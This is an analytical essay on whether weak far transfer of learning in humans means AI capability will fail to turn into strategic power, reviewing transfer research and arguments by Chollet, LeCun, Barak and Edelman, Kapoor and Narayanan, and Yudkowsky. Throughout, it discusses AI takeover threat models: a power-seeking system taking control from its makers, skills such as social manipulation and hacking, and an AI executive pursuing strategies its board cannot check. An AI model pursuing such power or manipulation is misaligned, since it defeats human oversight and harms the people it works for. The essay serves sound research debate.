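# Does weak far transfer in humans limit how AI capability turns into strategic power?

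## What transfer of learning is and why it matters for AI power

Transfer of learning is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. In near transfer, the two tasks are similar. For example, a mechanic who knows one model of car can usually repair the engine of its successor, because the design is much the same. In far transfer, the tasks are very different. A chess player who applied the maxim "control the centre" to a military campaign would be an example. Both examples come from *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992), an encyclopedia article for educators. Near transfer is common, but far transfer is rare, and psychologists who have tried to produce it by training have mostly failed.

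That failure is relevant to how much power AI systems could gain. They are already very good at some things, such as writing software. Some people fear that such a system could also become good at the things by which people and states gain power, and could then take power from its makers. If skills transfer as poorly in machines as they do in people, there may be less reason to worry. The question is whether the evidence from humans justifies that reassurance. This question is about what AI systems could do, not whether they would want power.

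### How far is far?

Researchers usually distinguish near from far transfer by how much two fields overlap. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala describe near transfer as carrying a skill between closely related fields, as when algebra helps a student with geometry. Far transfer carries it between loosely related fields, as if algebra helped the student with Chinese. Near transfer is so ordinary that people hardly notice it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives the example of a Samsung phone owner using an iPhone. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed the oldest explanation of transfer, the common-elements theory, in 1901. According to this theory, practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share features, so near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

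Perkins and Salomon call "near" and "far" intuitive notions and deny that they imply any strict measure of closeness. They give an example that is hard to classify. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs. Another puzzle has logically the same rules, but it involves three monsters passing crystal globes to one another, so transfer between the two could be called near or far. Most people who have solved one puzzle fail to see the connection, though they can use it once somebody points it out. Gobet and Sala accept that such cases exist but think most are easy to classify. Their own example uses the "n-back" exercise, in which a person says whether the current item matches the one shown n places earlier. Moving from 2-back to 3-back is near transfer, while a better score on an IQ test would be far transfer.

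Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) replaced the single scale with nine dimensions. Three concern the content of the transfer, meaning what the person learned and what the new task demands, and the other six concern the context. Suppose a pupil grows beans in a science lesson and learns that a fair test changes one thing at a time.

| Dimension | What varies | Example |
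|---|---|---|
| *Content* | | |
| Learned skill | How specific or general the lesson is | A fixed routine for testing beans, or the principle behind any fair test |
| Performance change | What sort of improvement counts | Faster work, fewer mistakes, or a different approach |
| Memory demands | How much the pupil must recall unaided | The teacher says "run a fair test", or the pupil has to think of it |
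| *Context* | | |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | From bean plants to magazine sales |
| Physical context | The place | From the school laboratory to the kitchen |
| Temporal context | The time that has passed | From the same afternoon to ten years later |
| Functional context | The purpose | From earning a mark to finding out why the car won't start |
| Social context | Who else takes part | From working alone to arguing in a committee |
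| Modality | The form of the task | From a written question to a real lamp with faulty wiring |

The content dimensions matter as much as the context dimensions. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training, Barnett and Ceci expected transfer most readily when a learner applies a deep principle to a specific task, the old and new tasks have similar requirements, and the new task places little demand on memory. The study's trainees practised learning names and faces, and they also improved at recalling names with occupations. The result with the monsters and globes also fits the point about memory, since a hint was enough to turn failure into success.

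Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, meaning one figure for the difference between trained and untrained groups in standard deviations. In their view, a century of research had given substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions and had left other critical conditions untested. Gobet and Sala disagree, arguing that far-transfer results across many kinds of training differ by little more than chance would produce. If Barnett and Ceci are right, the finding that training rarely transfers far partly reflects which conditions researchers happened to test. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, still find little agreement on when skills generalise, partly because researchers use "context" to mean a physical place in studies of memory but the training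 set-up in studies of sport.

The nine dimensions also give some idea of the distances that matter for AI. Going from a programming exercise that a computer can mark to the hostile takeover of a company changes the subject, the purpose, the time span and the number of other people involved. (Physical place probably means less to a program.)

### How a language model learns

Most leading general-purpose AI systems have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Since the text covers law, chemistry, gossip and football, a pretrained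 model has had a kind of practice in nearly every subject that people write about. This makes far transfer hard to establish, because a task that looks remote from the model's training may have appeared in the text.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and is rewarded for good outcomes. Human raters can supply the reward, or a computer can if it can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Much recent progress has come from this stage and from letting models work longer on each problem, whereas earlier progress came mostly from larger pretraining runs. Post-training raises the question of transfer most plainly, because we can ask whether a model rewarded for writing correct programs also gets better at negotiating.

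A model can also learn a new task while in use, through in-context learning. Given instructions, worked examples or the rules of an unfamiliar game in the prompt, the model performs the task with no change to its weights. This learning lasts only as long as the prompt, unless the software around the model saves notes for later use.

### What strategic power consists of

Strategic power is the ability to get and keep control over resources, institutions and other actors against opposition. It draws on forecasting events and how people will react to them, persuasion, negotiation, organising many people or programs around one plan, and making money. It also needs technical skill, from engineering to breaking into computers, and planning against opponents, which differs from ordinary planning because the opponents watch and adapt.

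Lists of this sort are common in writing about AI risk, but they differ in how capable a system must be. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers systems that outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The "system" may be many smaller systems working together, and the tasks that bring power can change as society and technology change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has six "superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists as strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification (an AI's ability to make itself more capable). Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially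 exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. Neither Carlsmith nor Bostrom requires a system to have every skill listed, since Carlsmith asks for only some of them and Bostrom thinks a system strong in one area, such as AI research, might use that strength to build the others.

The same guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse would be a better comparison, since the elephant has a much bigger brain but does not rule over mice. His objection concerns what a machine could achieve with greater ability, whereas weak transfer gives a reason to think the machine would lack that ability.

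### The transfer argument

Set out in steps, the inference from human training to AI power runs as follows.

1. Human training rarely transfers far.
2. This shows how intelligence works in general. It is not a quirk of human brains.
3. So an AI system's skill will stay close to the tasks on which developers trained it.
4. Strategic power needs many different skills, and developers cannot train a system in all of them.
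5. So AI capability will not spread into strategic power.

This argument is a reconstruction, and it would be unfair to attribute all five steps to any one person. The best-known sceptics, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, argue from related premises. They start from the situational view, the claim that intelligence exists only relative to particular problems, bodies, cultures and environments, and do not rely on training trials. The psychologists who pooled the trials were writing about people. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues call the failure of skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition", which is a strong form of step 1 and goes part of the way to step 2. But they found that the result was constant across human age groups and kinds of training, which does not show that it holds for all possible minds.

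The writer David Hugh-Jones comes closer to making the whole inference. In *Training AI will take longer than you think*, Hugh-Jones (2025) grants that neural networks can probably do anything humans can, but sees training them as the difficulty. Much of the skill in any job is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down, and nobody knows how well it transfers. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI that had learned to be a good lawyer would have a head start as a doctor, or whether a town planner from Leeds would have one in Bristol. People spend years specialising, so Hugh-Jones thinks we should probably expect the same of AI. This argument rests on everyday observation about careers and does not cite the trials. Its conclusion is also milder than step 5, because Hugh-Jones foresees "a slow grind" in which AI masters one field after another,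 and that process could still end with AI mastering them all.

Step 2 looks like the weak point, but there is a case for it. The common-elements theory is about tasks at least as much as it is about brains. If Latin sentence structure and calculus have nothing in common, no learner can carry anything from one to the other. But what two tasks share depends partly on what the learner can find in them. Perkins and Salomon point to arteries and electrical networks, which both branch because both have to deliver something to every part of a region. A learner who notices this has found a common element that others miss. Machines may find more such elements than people do, or fewer, and we can't learn which from trials on people.

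### Three meanings of "general"

Both sides of this dispute make claims about whether intelligence is "general", which can mean at least three things. *Spread*, or far transfer, means that training at one task improves performance at others the learner never practised. *Learning ability* means that the learner can pick up many different tasks, given practice at each. *Breadth* means that the system has already trained on many tasks and can do them now.

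Either of these can occur without the other. Some people excel in several fields, and Sala and colleagues attribute this to superior cognitive ability, which lets these people learn each field better and faster than others do. On that account, they have learning ability without much spread. Breadth without learning ability is possible too. The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* equates general intelligence with learning fast. It uses the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft well but does not go on learning. The essay's author therefore expects that a human opponent could study its habits over a month of games and come out ahead. Carlsmith similarly objects that the usual contrast between "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "narrow AI" blurs the difference between being able to learn a task and already being able to do it.

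All three steps of the transfer argument are about how far the gains from training spread to other tasks. Step 1 is about people, step 2 about intelligence in general, and step 3 about machines. Step 2's phrase "how intelligence works in general" can be misread as a claim about the ability to learn. The trials don't support that claim, since a volunteer whose IQ score stays flat after weeks of memory exercises can still learn Chinese.

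Step 4 depends on breadth and learning ability. Whether developers can train a system in all the skills that power requires depends on how much practice each skill takes and whether anyone can supply it. Hugh-Jones gives a reason to doubt that anyone can, because text is plentiful but tasks with right and wrong answers are rarer and more expensive to create. This argument is about the supply of training data and doesn't depend on transfer experiments in humans.

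Step 5 holds only if spread, learning ability and breadth all fall short. If only spread falls short, a developer could still train a system on forecasting, persuasion and the other skills one at a time, or the system could learn each skill when it needed it. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4, for which the human trials provide no evidence.

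## The case that intelligence is tied to its situation

Sceptics of AI takeover have several reasons for doubting that a capable machine would become powerful. Some deny that any intelligence is general. Others accept that AI may come to outdo people at most things but doubt that this would give it power.

### Chollet's essay of 2017

In 2017 François Chollet, who created a popular software library for building neural networks, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds an improved version of itself, which builds a better one again, until people are far behind. Chollet thinks this story wrongly treats intelligence as a property of a brain alone, which someone could turn up without changing anything around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of such an explosion, quoted much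 of the essay while disputing it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

Chollet's most abstract argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems does better than chance if we average over all possible problems. Suppose a program has seen a coin land heads twice and must guess the third flip. Of the two possible sequences that begin this way, one ends in heads and one in tails. If we count both equally, every rule for guessing scores 50%, and the same holds for longer sequences. A rule that does well on some sequences does equally badly on others. Chollet infers that we can call a method intelligent only relative to some specific problem. (The usual reply is that the real world is full of patterns, so an average over every possible world tells us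 little about it.)

The essay also points out that the Go programs of 2017 could only play Go, just as an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human is good at being human. Chollet imagines putting a newborn human brain into the body of an octopus on the sea floor, and doubts that it would survive more than a few days. Our brains have built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and they need these to start controlling a body. Upbringing matters too, since feral children who return to human culture can no longer acquire language. If a mind depends this much on its body and surroundings, we should not expect improving the brain alone to make it more capable, just as we would not expect a factory line to produce more because its conveyor belt runs faster.

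The essay's discussion of IQ bears most directly on power. In the passage in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), Chollet grants that a person with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed in life than one with an IQ of 70, but he sees no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is likely to have more impact than one with 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Plenty of mediocre scientists score the same. About 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and Chollet asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

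Chollet argues that our environment, not our brain, now limits what we can achieve. A gifted person 10,000 years ago grew up with a language of perhaps 5,000 words and no writing, and could do little with the gift. He thinks most human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions. On this view, an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. Chollet expects AI to add to civilisation's knowledge at a roughly steady pace rather than pull far ahead of civilisation.

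The comparison of IQs is weaker than it looks because high scores are so rare. Roughly 400 million people have an IQ of 124 or more. Even if each of the 50,000 people with very high scores were a thousand times more likely than each of the 400 million to make a discovery like Watson's, the larger group would still make eight times as many. The examples of the octopus and the feral children show that a mind needs suitable conditions to develop, but not that it stays narrow once it has had them. A language model's training text also contains much of the culture that feral children miss, and a model with internet access can use many of the books and tools in which Chollet locates human intelligence.

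The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with the essay that people who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. He mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But Barak thinks that scientific progress has accelerated, because scientists use its results, such as computers, to do more science. If someone could simulate a large population of average people and run the simulation fast, discovery would speed up. A machine might therefore have an extraordinary effect without being unusually intelligent.

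### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Two years later Chollet offered a definition of intelligence that allows for degrees. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and identifies intelligence with the efficiency. Skill by itself is poor evidence, because developers can "buy" it. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, a system can reach any level of skill at one task and still be bad at learning others. Leaving out its weightings, Chollet's formula is roughly:

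intelligence = average, over a range of tasks, of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

Generalising is harder the more the situations a system must handle differ from those it has met. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same chess rating, one after ten thousand games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the one that needed fewer games is more intelligent.

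This also explains why people easily expect too much of machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. We can therefore reasonably infer that the player is intelligent. But a chess program may have reached the same level in a way that leaves it unable to do anything else.

The distinction supports step 3 of the transfer argument, that an AI system's skill stays close to its training, because a machine's skill at one task is no sign that it can do others. But it counts against step 4, that developers cannot train a system in every skill that power requires. If enough data can produce any skill, developers could in principle train a system to persuade people, and its victims would be no safer because it had learned inefficiently. However, Hugh-Jones's worry about the supply of training data applies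 here. A system cannot learn to carry out a coup from millions of practice attempts, so efficient learning may be the only way to acquire the rarest and most important skills.

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on which it should be hard to gain skill just from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. Its puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that people are born with. The language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% four years later. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the public set of ARC puzzles, but not on the ones in this test. Chollet wrote that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had (quoted in Willison, 2024). By the standard of the 2019 paper, machines had begun to show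 some intelligence, and not just skill gained from built-in knowledge or training data.

In a later post, Chollet argues that intelligence is the rate at which a system converts experience into usable knowledge, and that this rate has an upper limit. He compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which can't get much rounder once it is already very round, and rejects the common picture of a tower that AI will make ever taller. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, takes Chollet to mean that people are already close to the limit and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from tools. Towell disagrees, because a person can write 500 variables in a notebook but still think about only seven or so at once, whereas AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, processes all the parts of a molecule together.

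This is quite different from the 2017 essay. An upper limit on learning efficiency would rule out an IQ of 10,000, but it would not confine a machine to one subject.

### LeCun and the illusion of human generality

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that even humans lack general intelligence. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) sets out LeCun's case in full.

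Their main example is chess. A program that anyone can run on a laptop plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, so he is good only by the standard of a species that is bad at chess. Evolution fitted us for survival in the physical world, so we find walking easy and long calculations hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Our intelligence seems general to us because we cannot perceive what we are unable to do.

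Hassabis objected that a brain, like a computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have so little of all three that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, storing an arbitrary rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of sixty yes-or-no facts takes 2^60 bits, about a billion billion, because each combination needs its own bit. A brain that could store a million billion bits would have room for about a thousandth of one such rule. But no existing computer could hold many of these rules either, and nearly all of them are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. This rough calculation shows that people are not universal learners, but Hassabis had not claimed that they were.

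The paper also argues that a machine with limited energy and computing power has less for each task when it spreads them over many. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for space in the network and performance on some of them gets worse. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry would match it. This is a stronger claim than step 3, because it suggests that skills may sometimes interfere with each other.

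Yet they also accept that joint training helps when tasks share an underlying structure. They recommend training systems on large amounts of unlabelled data to acquire generic knowledge, and giving them "world models", which represent how their surroundings behave, so that they can plan and handle tasks they have never practised. This makes far transfer, or something near it, an engineering goal.

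In place of artificial general intelligence, the paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they can't do. It is measured by how quickly a system learns. A system with this ability could learn fundraising, persuasion and military planning one at a time, so it would defeat step 4 even though the paper denies that intelligence is general. The paper also suggests combining specialists into larger systems, which might have all the skills that power requires even if no single part did.

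Goldfeder and colleagues do not predict that anyone will build this soon, and they doubt that today's kind of language model is the way to do it, partly because small errors accumulate. If each step of a long output has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% chance of error, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A long campaign for power would have many more steps. However, the formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A model that tests its work and repairs its mistakes can finish a task despite many errors.

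### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

Barak returned to the subject in 2022 with another computer scientist, Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They grant for the sake of argument that a single AI system will one day far outperform everyone alive in many fields, which Chollet and LeCun dispute. But they doubt whether its advantage would extend to long-term strategy.

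They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a piece of software or a design for a bridge. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out, such as a plan for a company's next decade. People would also have AI tools with only short-term goals, so the contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans using those tools. To win, the long-term AI would have to be so much more useful in several key domains that anyone who relied on short-term tools would fall badly behind.

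Barak and Edelman doubt this because they think extra ability stops paying off at long range. They illustrate the idea with a diagram about predictions at different horizons, meaning distances into the future:

1. At a short horizon there is little uncertainty, and a forecaster with modest skill, data and computing power can predict about as well as anyone could.
2. Further ahead, the uncertainty grows and the best possible forecast requires more skill. Here the abler forecaster has a real advantage.
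3. At some finite horizon, small differences that nobody could measure have grown into large ones, and the outcome becomes unpredictable. The best available forecast is then a rule of thumb, such as the average temperature for the time of year.
4. Using a rule of thumb takes only limited skill, so beyond this horizon a brilliant forecaster does no better than a competent one.

Weather forecasts behave this way. Large computer models are most useful from days to weeks ahead, and after that they lose their advantage over simple averages. Weather is chaotic, so even a large gain in ability may extend forecasts only a little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements then makes the forecast useful for two days longer. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate, about ten halvings, adds only about twenty days. Barak and Edelman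 think small differences matter in much the same way in politics and business, though they don't claim that either is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

Barak and Edelman apply this to running a company. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors could follow the reasoning. An AI chief executive might pursue a strategy too intricate to explain, much as a chess program might sacrifice its queen after calculating thousands of possible continuations. The board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable for planning long sequences of moves and countermoves. They are also sceptical about manipulation, noting that superior intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone.

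They see little evidence that talent for leadership carries over from one setting to another as talent for chess or mathematics does, and they contrast Steve Jobs's success at Apple with his failure at NeXT. They also cite Swedish data in which chief executives score lower than doctors on cognitive tests. And they think long-term strategy is hard to teach by reinforcement learning. If a reward comes only after many steps, and each step may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A company also can't return to an earlier position and try again, as a chess program can. This supports step 4, though reinforcement learning has advanced a lot since 2022, when it had achieved little outside games and other simple settings.

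One commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs only a single long-term strategy that beats people, so the case against takeover has to cover every such strategy. Another noted that science has long-term programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton sketched a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed it.

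An AI that could not predict events a year ahead could still gain power over that year. It could make better decisions than its rivals each week, revise its plans as events unfolded, and end the year with more money and allies than they had. Barak and Edelman would answer that people with short-term AI could do the same. That answer depends on people keeping control of AI tools about as good as their opponent's. Their argument is therefore strongest when a lone system faces well-equipped humans, and weaker if people have handed most of their short-term decisions to copies of that system.

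### Institutions as the limit on power

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge, but their main reason is how societies adopt new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades through people and organisations. They treat inventing new AI methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them as separate stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can move. They expect AI to advance well beyond its 2025 level and human work to consist increasingly of controlling it. They consider the usual conception of "superintelligence" incoherent.

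Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. The second is the same claim about persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason, which resembles Barak and Edelman's, is that chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks and people are already near the limit. The predictions cover only these kinds of forecasting and persuasion, so an AI that was unusually good at selling people things they wanted would not refute the second.

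By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted towards rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to test the drugs. They want to reform such institutions, and criticise both those who ignore the bottlenecks and those who want to preserve them.

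Kapoor and colleagues also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This could be because the skills that models gain from checkable tasks do not transfer far, or because models have had less practice at open-ended work, in which case better training could close the gap.

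The appeal to institutions only partly works as an argument about strategic power. Clinical trials slow down a company that obeys the law, but not someone willing to ignore the regulator, and people who seize power usually break such rules. Courts, banks, armies and employers can still stop them by refusing to cooperate. How well these institutions would resist an AI system depends on how much of their work they had already given to AI.

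### Which steps the sceptics support

None of these authors relies on step 1. The table shows where each of them stands on the other four steps.

| Author | Step 2: weak transfer reflects intelligence in general | Step 3: AI skill stays close to its training | Step 4: developers cannot train every skill | Step 5: capability does not become power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2017 | Supports: all intelligence is specialised | Supports, for the AI of 2017 | No direct claim | Supports: the environment is the bottleneck |
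| Chollet, 2019 and later | No direct claim | Partly: skill at one task is no sign of wider ability, but o3 adapted to new tasks | Against: enough data can buy any skill | Partly: learning efficiency has an upper limit |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Supports: even humans are specialists | Partly: tasks can interfere, but world models should help with new ones | Against: a system could learn anything important | No direct claim |
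| Barak and Edelman | No direct claim | Assume the opposite for the sake of argument | Partly: long-term strategy is hard to teach by reward | Supports: extra ability stops paying at long horizons |
| Kapoor and colleagues, with the 2025 essay | No direct claim | Partly: AI does worse on open-ended tasks | No direct claim | Supports: institutions limit the pace of change |

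## The case that general ability is real and human limits do not bind machines

Critics of the sceptical view make two replies that are easy to confuse. The first is that general ability exists, since some minds do well across a very wide range of problems, and there is no sign that human minds have reached the limit. The second is that human training trials are weak evidence about machines, because a volunteer doing memory exercises learns very differently from a language model in training.

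A person can accept either reply and reject the other. Someone might agree with Yann LeCun that human brains are specialised, yet think that a few weeks of exercises are a poor guide to the effects of training a network on a whole library. Someone else might think that people have real general ability but that practice adds only narrow skills, in machines as much as in people. The reply about general ability counts mostly against step 4 of the transfer argument, since a good enough learner could pick up each skill that power requires. The reply about training counts against step 2, the claim that weak transfer in people shows how all intelligence works.

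### An answer to "no free lunch"

François Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that a method can be intelligent only relative to a specific problem. In MIRI's reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers with an old formula for predicting coin flips, Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose a coin may be biased, and we start out thinking every possible bias equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is:

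(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record and taking the proportion of heads. Before any flips, the rule gives heads a chance of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of 151/227, or about 0.67.

The rule doesn't have to be tuned to a particular coin. After 200 flips, it gives 15/202, or about 0.07, for a coin that landed heads 14 times, and 147/202, or about 0.73, for one that landed heads 146 times. A fixed rule that always gives 0.73 would do slightly better on the second coin, because it would be right from the first flip, but it would be badly wrong about the first coin no matter how many times that coin was flipped.

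Yudkowsky ranks methods of prediction by how many kinds of world they can handle. The most general is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the observed data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Nobody could run it, because it would need unlimited computation.

| Method | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeating |
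|---|---|---|---|
| Always give 73% | Right from the first flip | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| Laplace's rule | Close after enough flips | Close after enough flips | Settles near 1/3 and misses the pattern |
| A person | Roughly right after enough flips | Roughly right after enough flips | Soon predicts each flip |
| Solomonoff induction | Close after enough flips | Close after enough flips | Soon predicts each flip, as it would for any pattern that a short program can produce |

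The extra generality reduces accuracy only slightly. On a fair coin, a chance run can skew the estimate from Laplace's rule for a while, but after 110 heads and 90 tails the rule gives heads a 55% chance, which is not much worse than 50%.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which counts every possible sequence equally. Almost all possible sequences have no pattern. If we write heads and tails as ones and zeros, fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than the sequence, because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences. So an average over all sequences is almost entirely an average over noise, which no method can predict.

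Yudkowsky points out that the real world is orderly, so past experience can still guide people in new places. People can work on the Moon, for example, because electrons have the same charge there as on Earth. He accepts that human intelligence is not absolutely general, since we would be helpless in a universe without such regularities, but it is still far more general than an octopus's.

He makes a similar point about Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement may be too specialised to manage eight arms. But people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. Any mind needs some experience of a new situation, though getting it might take three days rather than thirty years.

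The coin example shows that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, but it doesn't show that skills transfer. Laplace's rule learns about each coin separately. After 150 heads and 75 tails on one coin, its estimate for the next coin starts again at 50%.

### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis distinguishes general intelligence from universal intelligence, which would be good at every possible problem. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes his argument with LeCun. Hassabis accepts that no finite system can be universal, and that any real learner must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but he says that brains are still "extremely general". When LeCun pointed out how badly people play chess, Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains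 that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis's other argument, that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, treats brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised general-purpose computers. This argument is weaker than the one about inventing chess, because the chip in a washing machine is also an approximate Turing machine, so this property can't be what makes people clever. A Turing machine can compute anything computable if someone supplies the right program, but a learner has to find that program from limited experience.

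Barak and Edelman draw a different lesson from the same theory. Very simple units can carry out any computation if there are enough of them, and the limit is then the resources of the whole system, not the complexity of each unit. They think language, printing and the internet have joined people into a similar kind of system. In their view, the 747 shows how general a society can be, since no single person could design and build one.

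Hassabis's position also doesn't imply that today's AI is general. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he called AI systems at the time "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

### Chimpanzees and the range of human ability

Chollet argued that people with extremely high IQs don't have extreme power, so a superhuman brain would not lead to it either. Yudkowsky thinks this is very weak evidence about superhuman brains, because all human brains are similar. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's.

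He also gives a genetic reason for the similarity. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (1/2^10 = 1/1,024). Natural selection can hardly favour genes for an ability that appears so rarely, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species before evolution can build on them. People therefore differ mostly in small ways.

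The difference between species can be much larger. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If we had studied only chimpanzees and seen that even the cleverest built no rockets, we might have concluded that no animal could. Yudkowsky thinks Chollet makes the same mistake when he infers the limits of machines from those of humans. A milder version of the comparison appears in *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Chimpanzees communicate and use tools but have not built a technological civilisation, so it makes sense to speak of a human level, even if some aliens might be better than us at chess and worse at mathematics.

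This is a good answer to the argument from IQ, because differences within one species don't tell us the limit for all minds. But the comparison with chimpanzees is a single case, and humans and chimpanzees differ in many other ways, including speech, hands and how well they cooperate. We can't use it to estimate how much power a machine would gain from being somewhat more intelligent than we are.

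### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol, first learned from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. It played against itself for three days, adjusting its play after each game based on what had led to a win, and then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

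Human Go players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents. Yudkowsky says even the most talented person could not reinvent the game alone and then beat a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo Zero did much better without learning from human games, so we can't infer a machine's limits without human culture from a person's. Yudkowsky asks why a future "AGI Zero" could not overtake human knowledge of reasoning and science in the same way.

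One possible answer is that Go is unusually easy to practise. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so a program can practise quickly, and every game has a clear result. Both players can also see the whole board. "Games are a very, very unusual thing", the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told *Quanta Magazine*, in an article that Mind Matters (2021) quotes. A system trying to take over a company could not see its rivals' plans or rehearse the takeover a million times. Mathematics and programming are more like Go than persuasion and politics are, because a computer can check many of the answers.

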